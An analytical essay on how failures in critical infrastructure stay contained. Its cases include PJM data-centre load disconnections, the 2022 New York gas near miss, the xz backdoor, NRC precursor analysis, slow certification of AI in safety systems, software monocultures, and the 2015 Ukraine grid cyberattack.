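High frequency did not bring this event close to a large blackout. Generators in the eastern United States must stay connected indefinitely at frequencies up to about 60.5 hertz. PJM has around 10,000 megawatts of such large computing loads, and if frequency rises roughly in proportion to the loss, losing all of them at once would raise it from 60 hertz by about a quarter of a hertz. Voltage is more worrying, because each disconnection raised it and made the next more likely, much as in Spain in 2025. The sequence stopped after two steps, but voltage would have been harder to control on a mild spring night, with lightly loaded lines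 and fewer generators running.

The incident stayed contained mainly because of design, above all the size of the eastern grid. Henry (2026) writes in *Large Load Risk* that existing controls restored normal conditions but took longer than usual.

It was also at least the third such event in the area. The disconnection of about 1,500 megawatts in July 2024 came from a mismatch between two protective schemes. As NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains, a faulty line reconnected repeatedly, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Many data centres switch to backup power after three dips in a minute and stay on it until someone reconnects them by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand disconnected at the line's third attempt to reconnect and did not return for hours. Another 1,500 megawatts or so disconnected in February 2025, according to PJM.

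Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon's cloud business, argues in POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong, because switching to a battery does a data centre almost no harm, while losing its computers does a great deal. But companies copied the same designs from site to site, so the sites all react together, which makes this a common-cause failure.

### The rules for data centres

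On 4 May 2026, before the largest event, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind. It was the third in NERC's history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). NERC had seen demand disappear within seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses" (NERC, *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update*, 2026).

NERC's alert *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) lists seven "essential actions" for grid companies, such as collecting data centres' protection settings, studying what happens if many centres disconnect together, and installing fault recorders. The companies had to report back by 3 August but face no penalty for leaving the actions undone.

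Binding rules are following in stages. On 16 July, six days before the Virginia event, FERC ordered NERC to submit its first standards for data centres by the end of the year. Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the standards passed their final industry ballot in October and would apply to sites of 50 megawatts or more. NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

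This first set does not require data centres to ride through a disturbance, which means staying connected during brief dips and swings. PJM expects a NERC standard on that in 2027. Texas has had its own ride-through rule in force since 1 August 2026. PJM has proposed one for its region from 16 January 2027, but existing sites would have a year to comply (PJM (2026)). PJM also forecasts that up to 30,000 megawatts of these loads will be added by 2030, so the risk may grow faster than these rules can reduce it.

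### New York's gas supply, December 2022

During the December 2022 storm, wells and equipment froze in the two shale regions that supply much of the north-eastern United States, cutting gas production by 23% in one and 54% in the other (POWER). On the morning of 24 December, pressure fell in the pipelines that supply Con Edison, New York City's main gas utility. The company declared an emergency and started its own plant to turn stored liquefied gas back into vapor.

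A gas network is much harder to restart than a power grid. If the network loses pressure, flames go out and air may enter the pipes. Workers then have to close the valve at each building, clear the pipes, and go back to relight the appliances. The federal inquiry, as quoted by Concentric Energy Advisors, estimated that reconnecting 130,000 customers would have taken five to seven weeks. It also estimated that if most of the system had failed, more than a million would have had no heating for months, with temperatures outside around −15°C.

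The liquefied gas plant was a deliberate backup, and staff used it in time, but the weather also helped. In a statement published by FERC, NERC's head, Jim Robb, said a disruption to New York's gas supply would have been "highly likely" if Christmas Day had not been warmer.

This near miss is the strongest evidence, among those described here, against the claim that failures stay bounded in duration. The gas pipes would have survived, as most equipment does in a blackout, but restoring service would still have required a visit to every home. The public did not hear about it until regulators described it the following September, according to E&E News' *FERC outlines 'catastrophic' gas, grid threats*.

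### The xz backdoor, 2024

xz is a free data-compression program that comes with most versions of the Linux operating system. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing useful work to it and gradually gained control of its releases from the volunteer who maintained it. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version containing a backdoor. On several common kinds of Linux, the software that handles remote logins loads part of xz, and the hidden code would have let anyone with a secret key run commands on those machines.

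Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was measuring the speed of a database when he noticed that logins on his test machine were using too much processor time. They took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to xz and published a warning on 29 March, about five weeks after the first bad release.

By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian, Fedora and other Linux systems, but not the stable versions that most servers run. Releasing software to test versions first kept the damage small, but the attacker had worked hard to hide the backdoor, and some new stable versions were due within weeks.

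Someone else might have caught the backdoor later. The first bad version also caused errors in a tool for checking memory use, and Linux developers were already planning a change that would have stopped the login software from loading xz. Still, luck played a larger part here than in the grid cases, because Freund found the backdoor by chance while working on something else. He could trace it because he had the skill and the code was open to inspection.

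### Two splits of the European grid

The continental European grid has split twice with a wider margin. On 4 November 2006, a German operator switched off a high-voltage line over the River Ems so that a cruise ship could pass beneath it. Staff had not properly checked whether the grid could then survive another loss. Half an hour later an overloaded line tripped, and a cascade split the grid into three parts.

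The western part of the grid was about 9,000 megawatts short of power. Its frequency fell to 49 hertz, and load shedding cut off more than 15 million households. That was 1.5 hertz above the level at which power stations disconnect, and most of the load-shedding stages remained unused. Operators rejoined the parts in 38 minutes and restored power to nearly everyone within two hours. The north-east, which had too much power, had a smaller margin. Its frequency briefly reached about 51.4 hertz, and many power stations disconnect at 51.5.

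On 8 January 2021, an overloaded connection in a Croatian substation tripped, and the grid split in two. The north-western part was about 6,300 megawatts short, but its frequency fell only to 49.74 hertz, well above the threshold for general load shedding. France and Italy cut off about 1,700 megawatts of industrial customers who were paid to accept such cuts. Very few other customers lost power, and operators rejoined the grid after about an hour.

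Automatic load shedding saved the grid in 2006, and reserves and paid interruptions saved it in 2021. Both cases are good evidence for the third premise, because the defences handled a dangerous event of the kind their designers had planned for and still had capacity left.

### How the US nuclear regulator measures a near miss

So far the judgements of "close" and "not close" have been informal. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) quantifies them for nuclear plants. Since 1979, it has reviewed operating problems to find precursors, which are events that could have led to reactor core damage. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes how it ranks them by the probability of core damage given what happened.

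To assess a near miss, the NRC starts with a model of the plant that lists the sequences of failures leading to core damage and the probability of each step. Analysts mark the equipment that failed as failed. They leave all other equipment at its ordinary failure probability, even if it worked during the event, so good luck doesn't lower the estimated risk.

For a fault that lay undiscovered for a time *t*, the increase in the probability of core damage is:

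ΔP = (rate with the fault − normal rate) × t

In 2024, the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania had an emergency diesel generator out of action. The NRC counted 96 days of exposure. To see how such a fault becomes a probability, take a simplified plant with two generators and these invented numbers:

- The plant loses outside power 0.03 times a year.
- Each generator fails 2% of the time when needed, independently of the other.
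- If both fail, staff can't restore power in time in 5% of cases.

Normally the rate of core damage from this sequence is 0.03 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.6 in a million a year. With one generator broken, it is 0.03 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 30 in a million a year. The fault lasted 96 days, about 0.26 of a year, so it raised the probability of core damage by about 8 in a million. That exceeds the NRC's threshold of one in a million for counting a fault as a precursor. The NRC rated the real fault "white", a category for increases of roughly one to ten in a million.

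Some precursors are far more serious. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC estimated the probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

Adding up precursors can also test an accepted estimate of risk. The first such study, published in 1982, covered 1969 to 1979 and implied one core-damage accident every 200 to 600 reactor-years. An official study in 1975 had estimated about one every 20,000 reactor-years. The industry thought the new figure was much too high, and a large part of it came from Three Mile Island. But a short record of accidents could not have given this warning with any precision.

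The method depends on the model, so it can miss sequences that nobody has thought of. For example, a model built on Forsmark's safety analysis would not have accounted for the 2006 voltage surge before it happened.

### Why people learn the wrong lesson

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley's *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) describes an experiment in which NASA staff and students rated the manager of a space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the outcome differed. Participants rated the manager almost as highly when the spacecraft escaped disaster only by luck as when nothing went wrong, and much lower when the mission failed.

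In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely sandstorm, with a 40% chance that a severe storm would wreck its wheels. Some learned that the rover had already come through sandstorms unharmed. About 75% of them chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others. Dillon and Tinsley attribute the difference to a lower sense of danger among those who knew of the earlier storms.

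A few successes are weak evidence, as the example of the five near misses shows, and they hardly justify so large a change. In the drivers' defense, a rover that has survived several storms may be tougher than its engineers thought, so the stated 40% may be too high.

In later work with Matthew Cronin, Tinsley and Dillon also found that people take more precautions when a near miss is described as a disaster that almost happened than when it is described as one that did not happen. The figure of "4 minutes and 37 seconds" may have been useful for this reason, even though it is too exact. The Texas legislature passed its winter rules within four months, though the deaths and the days without power would probably have been enough to prompt them.

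The disconnections in Virginia got a slower response. In its review of the 2024 event, NERC warned that the risk could grow quickly, but it also noted that frequency and voltage had stayed at safe levels. When a larger event followed in July 2026, the data centres still had no binding ride-through rule. Some of that delay is the normal pace of writing standards, and FERC had ordered the first ones before the July event. Afterwards, a PJM executive called this kind of operation "unsustainable" (PJM).

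### What a count for grids or clouds would need

Nobody publishes a comparable figure for power grids or cloud-computing companies. Producing one would take four things that the NRC already has.

The first is an agreed bad outcome to measure against, such as the collapse of a whole interconnection or the loss of every region of a large cloud for more than a day. Core damage is an unusually clear endpoint, clearer than "a catastrophic outage."

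Operators would also have to report events in which no customer lost service. ERCOT's count of sudden disconnections of large loads has risen since 2023, according to Savalia. But the public did not learn of Con Edison's emergency for nine months, and a cloud company can usually keep a near miss private.

Someone then has to replay the event with one thing changed. For a grid, this means a simulation that includes protection settings and the behaviour of large customers, which NERC asks companies to collect information on in its alert. This is harder for a cloud. The NRC can maintain a model of each US reactor because reactors change slowly, but a cloud company changes its software every day, so a model of last month's system may already be wrong.

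The last requirement is a failure probability for each remaining defence, including the staff. Control-room staff in Texas ordered the right power cuts in time, but an analyst following the NRC's method would need to estimate how often a trained crew would do so. Simulator exercises could provide a rough estimate.

Even a rough estimate of the chance of a total collapse that night would be useful. If the chance was 10%, this one event in a twenty-year record implies a collapse about every 200 years, and if it was 50%, about every 40 years. Sixty years without a collapse would not be enough to distinguish those rates with any confidence, but a good simulation of ten minutes in February 2021 might be.

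## Slow equipment replacement and safety certification as brakes on automation

The fifth premise is that AI adoption will not remove existing protections faster than it adds new ones. In the best-known defence of this premise, the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, operators and regulators will have years to learn how AI fails in power stations and signalling centres before most of these sites depend on it.

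### Why AI might spread slowly where errors are dangerous

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and adopting those products. AI does good or harm mainly once people use it, so they think their argument holds however fast the models improve.

They expect the later steps to be slow in dangerous work, partly because testers cannot foresee every condition in which people will use a complex model. Developers also have to learn from real use, which they can safely expand only a little at a time. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. Organisations are slow to change too. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until owners rearranged them around production lines.

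The main evidence is a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individual people will do, such as commit another crime. Most of these tools rely on decades-old statistical methods. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a more complex tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in testing because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases.

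Regulation is a secondary part of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor think careless companies often do worse in the market, as when the self-driving company Cruise lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo. They want regulators to step in where companies can leave others to bear the damage from accidents, and they point out that AI in aviation has had to meet the industry's existing safety standards.

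None of the 50 tools runs a machine, so the list is weak evidence about power grids or railways. The age of the equipment and its certification rules are more direct evidence.

### How fast equipment turns over

If equipment lasts 40 years and its ages are evenly spread, the owner replaces 2.5% of it each year. Even if every new unit from today had AI built in, only a quarter of the equipment would have it after ten years, and half after twenty.

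In 2014 the US Department of Energy put the average age of large transformers in service at 38 to 40 years. Railway signals can last longer, and parts of the New York subway still use signalling equipment from the 1930s. In 2017 the European Court of Auditors found that the EU's common signalling system, planned since the 1990s, covered only 8% of the main rail corridors.

Controllers have shorter lives. The US standards institute NIST gives 10 to 15 years for industrial control equipment, compared with three to five for office computers. The other lives in this table are typical engineering figures:

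| Equipment | Typical life (years) | Replaced each year | Replaced after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | 40 or more | Up to 2.5% | Up to 25% |
| Railway signalling | 30 to 40 | 2.5% to 3.3% | 25% to 33% |
| Electromechanical relays | 40 | 2.5% | 25% |
| Digital relays | 15 to 20 | 5% to 7% | 50% to 67% |
| Plant controllers | 10 to 15 | 7% to 10% | 67% to 100% |

The 2.5% figure therefore overstates how much slow equipment replacement delays automation. Nearly all the control equipment, which doesn't include the transformers themselves, could be replaced within 15 or 20 years. Owners can also fit sensors to an old transformer and send the readings to an AI system without replacing anything.

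Growth weakens the brake further. If a grid whose equipment lasts 40 years also expands by 3% a year, it will be 34% larger after ten years, and 44% of its equipment will be new. Many grids are now growing to supply data centres, so they are buying equipment faster than they would just to replace what wears out.

### What certification demands

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a boiler when the pressure gets too high. Engineers first work out how reliable the safety function has to be. Suppose the pressure rises dangerously once every ten years, and the owner will accept one explosion in 20,000 years. The shutdown may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed. That puts it at the third of the standard's four *safety integrity levels*:

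| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for functions used rarely | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in constant use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers can calculate these rates for hardware that wears out at random. Software does not wear out, and a faulty program fails every time the same conditions arise, so the standard instead prescribes how engineers must specify, write, review and test software, with stricter methods at higher levels. The 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at level 2 and above.

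Aviation regulators accept a similar standard, DO-178C, for software on aircraft. It has five levels, based on the worst effect a failure could have. Level A software, whose failure could cause a crash, must meet 71 objectives, while software whose failure would have only minor effects must meet 26. Developers must trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and all the code back to a requirement.

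At Level A they must also show that every condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For the rule "raise the wheels if the aircraft is airborne and the pilot has moved the lever", three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

A learned model fits these standards badly. Training sets the thousands or millions of numbers that determine a neural network's behaviour, and nobody can trace one of those numbers to a requirement. The Level A test also loses most of its value because the network does nearly the same multiplications whatever the input, so a handful of tests can run all of its code and reveal almost nothing about how it will behave.

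Engineers can verify the finished model by testing it as a whole only when the required reliability is relatively low. By the rule of three, they need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a function fails less than once in 1,000 times. That is feasible if the trials resemble real emergencies. Showing fewer than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years. Running a thousand copies side by side would reduce that to about 34 years, but any retraining could mean starting the test again.

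Engineers can greatly reduce the certification an AI model needs by letting it propose actions and having a simple, certified program block any that fall outside safe limits. The safety case then rests on the simple program. Certification is therefore a strong brake on using AI as the final safeguard, but a weaker one on using AI alongside it.

### Oconee's digital controls

Even ordinary software can take years to license. Duke Energy wanted to replace the ageing analogue protection system that shuts down the reactors in an emergency at its Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina. The NRC had approved the new system's computer platform for general use in 2000. Duke applied to install it in 2005, withdrew the application and applied again in January 2008. The NRC approved the change two years later, and Duke installed the system in the first reactor in 2011 and in the last of the three in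 2013.

The new system contained no AI, and plants in other countries already used the platform. One of the NRC's main worries was common-cause failure, since the same software would run in every redundant channel. Duke therefore installed separate equipment that could start emergency cooling if the software failed in every channel at once. The long review led to this added safeguard, but it also kept old equipment with scarce spare parts in service longer.

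### Rules written for AI

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The act's preamble gives two examples, systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud data centres. A system that forecasts electricity demand would probably not count. The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, make it keep logs, design it so that people can oversee it, and show that it is accurate and robust. Makers of infrastructure systems assess their own compliance with these rules.

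These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law has moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already come under EU safety law, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to get the technical standards they need to comply. The law also gives the EU's AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

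Most systems sold before the new date are exempt unless the maker later changes the design significantly, so a controller sold in late 2027 could run for 15 years without having to meet the duties. Slow replacement works against safety here because it keeps equipment that predates the rules in service.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the AI Act as one of the laws that keep adoption slow, so the postponement weakens their case somewhat. Older safety rules still apply, whether or not a product contains AI.

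The main international guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, is voluntary. The US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote this guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), with other US agencies and those of six allied countries. It recommends that operators understand the risks of AI, check that they have a good reason to use it, test and govern it, and keep human oversight and failsafes. It describes how a model can become less accurate when the plant changes, and how false alarms can distract staff. Recovery may also take longer if nobody can explain a model's decisions, because staff cannot easily find the error.

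Aviation regulators plan to introduce AI in steps. The 2023 roadmap from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, starts with AI that assists people, and the agency does not expect autonomous airliners before 2035. In November 2025 it proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The US regulator's 2024 roadmap starts with models that stay fixed after training and postpones those that keep learning in service. These plans come closest to the gradual adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

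### AI above the certified layer

A serious objection is that AI can influence what a certified device does without replacing it. CISA's guidance lists typical uses of AI by distance from the physical equipment. Predictive models are mostly used in or near the plant to spot faults, predict maintenance needs and advise staff. Large language models are mostly used in business systems, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

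Suppose an AI system forecasts demand of 27,000 megawatts for tomorrow evening, and the grid company schedules power stations to supply that plus 1,500 megawatts of reserve. If demand turns out to be 30,000 megawatts, the grid is 1,500 megawatts short and some customers lose power, even though every certified relay has worked correctly.

Human planning has already contributed to failures in this way, through the schedule of power stations before the Iberian blackout, and so has ordinary software, through the missing alarms in Wyoming.

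AI can influence infrastructure more slowly through maintenance. National Grid's ranking of its transformers left North Hyde without continuous monitoring. An AI system might have used the 2018 moisture reading to rank North Hyde higher, or it might have made the same mistake at every similar site.

The certified layer still limits the damage from bad advice. In the forecasting example, load shedding means that a wrong forecast causes a partial power cut instead of a collapse. But load shedding does not work against every kind of failure, as the Iberian blackout showed.

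AI can also write the code for certified devices. If engineers review and test that code as strictly as their own, the safety standard remains effective. Narayanan and Kapoor note that developers already check AI-written code with *formal verification*, which means mathematically proving that a program meets its specification. If AI reduces the work needed to produce these proofs and the required documents, certification will be faster but no less strict. This would help much more with conventional programs than with learned models, which often lack a complete specification to check against.

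### The critics and the authors' reply

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to start improving itself rapidly within years, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor studied the wrong adopters. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, and that many people use AI without waiting for their institutions' approval. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. An engineer at a power company could consult a chatbot just as easily. But the group concedes that industrial uses face more barriers, though it expects AI to help overcome them.

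Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that having access to AI is not the same as relying on it. Most tasks are mundane even in risky fields, and many doctors who use AI use it for work like transcribing notes. In 2024, about 12% of doctors in an American Medical Association survey had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys measured different things, and neither covered infrastructure.

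Their stronger reply is that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so a better model can't remove them. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. They admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

Another critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that slow adoption reflects how institutions work and does not make the technology itself normal. This objection matters less for infrastructure, because slow institutions would protect it whatever AI turns out to be, but only as long as they stay slow.

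Governments can change safety certification rules much faster than a grid company can replace its transformers. The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI days before they were due to apply. In 2023 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave nuclear plants more ways to justify digital systems that are exposed to common-cause failure, and in May 2025 the president ordered it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

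Narayanan and Kapoor want some of the rules to change as well. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call institutions an important source of stability but say they need serious reform, and they criticise people who defend the status quo for its own sake. Reform need not make infrastructure less safe, but anyone who relies on slow certification to keep failures bounded is relying on a policy that even its best-known defenders would partly change.

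### Slow change also delays repairs

Slow equipment replacement and safety certification also delay the correction of old flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that attackers don't face the same delays. An attacker can use a new AI model without first reorganising a company or satisfying a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor count power grids among the systems that are currently under-defended, and they propose investing in resilience, for example by using AI to search those systems for weaknesses before attackers do.

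Finding more weaknesses creates more repair work, and the repairs can themselves cause failures. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes organisations racing to fix flaws that AI had helped to find, including a set in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world. The urgent updates caused some limited outages and delays. On 17 November 2026 the US National Security Agency lost an internal network that carries classified information. The agency said this happened during routine maintenance, but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems did "not come back up" after the PHP repairs.

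That is only weak evidence that AI is making outages more common. In the same week or so, Microsoft's email went down, US flights were grounded, JPMorgan Chase had payment delays and Apple had problems. The government and the companies found no sign that these were linked, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

According to Google, attackers now use language models to work out from a new patch which flaw it fixes. Every machine without the patch is then an easier target. If a plant can update a controller only during its yearly shutdown, a flaw discovered at a random time will stay open for six months on average, and for up to a year. Updating sooner means stopping the plant or installing a change that nobody has fully tested.

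AI might eventually ease this by writing and testing repairs as quickly as it finds flaws. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist quoted by Grantham-Philips and colleagues, thinks AI is still better at exploiting flaws than repairing them.

### Where there is no such brake

Slow equipment replacement and safety certification do little to delay automation in cloud computing, payments software and data centres. Large cloud companies plan to replace servers after about five or six years, and they can change the software every day. No regulator certifies a cloud update before its release. According to the AI Futures Project, Microsoft's chief executive said in 2025 that AI wrote 30% of the company's code.

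Banks are supervised more closely, including through the tests that DORA requires in the EU, but they do not need a regulator's approval for each change. The delays at JPMorgan Chase came from a software bug. These industries have to rely on staged rollouts, rollback and independent cells for protection, and companies can weaken or skip these measures without replacing any equipment.

Infrastructure that changes slowly is also connected to infrastructure that changes quickly. A data centre can go from planning to operation in a few years, while the grid that has to absorb a mass disconnection like the one in Virginia in July 2026 may rely on 40-year-old transformers.

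## Old, mixed and separate systems as an unplanned barrier

Owners replace equipment slowly, so most infrastructure is a mixture of old and new machines from different makers, and some of it has no connection to the rest. This mixture can contain a failure, though hardly anyone planned it for that purpose. A cascade cannot reach unconnected equipment, a flaw in one product does not disable the others, and an attacker cannot send commands to equipment that works only by hand.

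These barriers appear in none of the five premises. If they explain part of the good record, then incentives, regulation and engineering explain less of it. A company could also weaken the barriers by modernising, without breaking a rule or knowing that it had lost a protection.

### Grids with no path between them

North America has four main grids (the eastern, western, Texas and Québec interconnections), connected by direct-current (DC) links. Electronic converters at each end of a DC link set its flow, so unlike an ordinary alternating-current line, it doesn't pick up extra load when lines around it trip. If the grid at one end collapses, the grid at the other end loses only the power the link was carrying.

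The 2003 blackout covered much of Ontario but did not spread into Québec, whose links to its neighbours are mainly DC.

The boundaries between the Texas, eastern and western grids exist for reasons other than containing failures. Texas power companies kept their lines inside the state largely to avoid federal regulation. Engineers joined the eastern and western grids with alternating-current lines in 1967, but the lines were too weak to keep such large grids reliably synchronized, so power companies separated the grids again in 1975.

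A cascade can also create its own boundaries. In simulations on a model of the western US grid, *A study of cascading failures in real and synthetic power grid topologies* (2016) found that large cascades stopped once the network had broken into small, disconnected islands. By then many customers have lost power, so a boundary that already exists is much more useful.

### The best size for a grid

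If boundaries limit blackouts, smaller grids might be safer. Carreras, Newman and Dobson tested this in *Does size matter?* (2014) using the OPA model, in which demand grows and companies strengthen lines after blackouts. They compared one connected grid with several separate grids that together were the same size. Each separate grid had 100 nodes, such as power stations and substations.

The separate grids had more blackouts, because each had fewer power stations and routes to use when demand jumped. The average blackout cut off about the same share of demand in both cases. But the connected grid had a heavy tail of very large blackouts, which was faint at 800 nodes and clear at 1,600. The small grids had no such tail.

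To weigh frequent small blackouts against rare large ones, the researchers assumed that a blackout twice as large also lasts twice as long and so costs four times as much. The best size is the one at which the connected grid's risk is lowest compared with that of the separate grids. It depends on how likely an overloaded line is to fail:

| Chance that an overloaded line fails | Best size (nodes) |
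|---|---|
| 7.5% | 230 |
| 3.7% | 332 |
| 2.8% | 449 |
| 1.8% | 656 |
| 0.9% | 1,895 |

David Newman told Nextgov in *How the U.S. Power Grid Is Like a Big Pile of Sand* (2014) that the best size for a power grid was 500 to 700 nodes. The western US grid has more than 16,000.

These results are not enough to conclude that the western grid should be cut into 25 pieces. Connecting grids helps most at the best size, but it still helps at much larger sizes. With a 3.7% chance of failure, the connected grid had the lower risk up to about 1,000 nodes. The best size also depends heavily on the assumed cost of blackouts. A 2016 study of real blackouts by the same researchers assumed that duration rises only with the square root of size, which would reduce the cost of large blackouts and make the best grid larger. The simulated grids were also artificial and uniform, so their nodes don't correspond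 neatly to real substations.

Scala and De Sanctis Lucentini (2015), in *The equal load-sharing model of cascade failures in power grids*, also found that larger grids collapse more abruptly, and they warn about plans to merge national grids into "super-grids". Their model spreads a failed line's load equally over all the other lines, however far away, so it is weaker evidence about real networks than the OPA results.

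### What isolation cost Texas

During the freeze of February 2021, grid operators in Texas had to cut off as much as 20,000 megawatts of demand, while the state's DC links to other grids could bring in only about 1,200 megawatts. The same separation that would have kept a collapse in Texas from spreading also limited how much power the state could import.

More links might have prevented much of the harm. Goggin (2026), in *Winter Storm Fern Shows the Value of Transmission and Diverse Generation*, argues that lines to the Southeast could have kept the heat on for Texans in 2021. He wrote the paper for the Niskanen Center, which campaigns for more transmission. His figures also show that short lines would not have been enough, because Texas's neighbours were nearly as short of power as Texas was. On the morning of 15 February, demand on conventional power stations in the neighbouring region,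 SPP, was at 99% of its nine-year peak. In the Carolinas, it was at only 58% of the peak there.

Power transfers between regions helped during the winter storms of early 2026. Goggin estimates that one more gigawatt of capacity between a pair of regions would have been worth $15 million to $89 million over 12 days, depending on the pair. He calculates this from differences in power prices, so it reflects cheaper electricity more than avoided blackouts. He also estimates that connecting the eastern regions and Texas would cut the generating capacity they need by 137 gigawatts. But if companies built fewer power stations as a result, each region would depend more on the lines between them.

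Additional DC links would avoid much of this conflict. They let a grid import power without synchronising with its neighbour, though the converters are expensive. Carreras and colleagues suggest a similar design, in which weak links join tightly connected regions.

### One flaw in every copy

Separating two systems does not protect them from a software fault that both already contain. In 2003 Dan Geer and six other computer security experts made this argument in *CyberInsecurity* about Microsoft Windows, which then ran on more than 90% of personal computers. They compared its dominance to a *monoculture*, a region planted with a single crop, which one disease can destroy. They suggested that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry.

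Suppose a company has 1,000 controllers, and each product on the market has a 2% chance per year of a flaw that stops every copy. If all 1,000 are the same product, the company loses all of them about once in 50 years. If it splits them evenly among five products, a flaw in one disables only 200.

Like separate grids, a mixed fleet fails more often but very rarely fails completely. The company now has a failure in about one year in ten (1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%), and its average loss is still 20 controllers a year. Losing all 1,000 now takes five different flaws in the same year, which has a chance of about 3 in a billion.

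This works only if the other 800 controllers can carry on. If a process needs all five products, a flaw in any one of them stops it, and variety has made the company worse off. The products also have to be different inside. If a tenth of the flaws are in a software library that all five products share, the chance of losing everything rises from 3 in a billion to 1 in 500. Variety also costs money, because staff have to learn and update five products. An attacker who breaks into one product may still be able to reach the others.

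### Who escaped the CrowdStrike failure

The faulty CrowdStrike file of July 2024 affected only Windows computers that ran CrowdStrike's software, so Macs and Linux machines kept working. Some Linux systems had crashed in a similar way, but in April rather than July, so the two groups did not fail together. China largely escaped because hardly anyone there uses CrowdStrike, according to the BBC's *How China swerved worst of global tech meltdown*. Most of the reported problems there were at foreign businesses such as international hotel chains. China's use of different software was partly deliberate, since its government has pushed companies to replace foreign software.

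Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed less than 1% of the world's Windows computers. That was enough to ground airlines and disrupt hospitals, because CrowdStrike sells mainly to large organisations, which tend to install the same product everywhere. The variety of the world's computers does little to protect an airline whose check-in desks all run the same software.

Southwest Airlines reportedly does not use CrowdStrike, according to Kotaku, and if so, its choice of security product kept it flying. A popular story instead credits the age of its computers, claiming that they still ran Windows 3.1, which dates from 1992. Kotaku rejects this story, and OSnews' *No, Southwest Airlines is not still using Windows 3.1* traced it to a social media post whose author later admitted to "trolling". He then claimed that the story had turned out to be true, but his evidence was a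 newspaper article quoting someone who thought that some of Southwest's systems looked as if they had been designed on Windows 95. The faulty file would not have affected a computer running Windows 3.1, but it did not affect new Macs either.

Southwest's older software had itself caused a major disruption in December 2022, when the airline's crew-scheduling systems could not keep up with changes after a winter storm. Southwest cancelled more than 60% of its flights on two days.

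### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

The best evidence that old ways of working can limit a failure comes from Ukraine. On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC and SANS, describes how they did it. E-ISAC shares security information among North American electricity companies, and SANS trains security staff.

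1. The attackers sent office staff emails with infected documents, which let them into the companies' business networks.
2. They stole passwords and used them to reach the networks that control the grid. They probably had six months or more to study these.
3. On the day, they took over the control software and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations.
4. They overwrote the internal software of devices that passed commands to the substations, so that staff could not simply close the breakers again from the control room. They also erased computers and flooded a call centre with calls.

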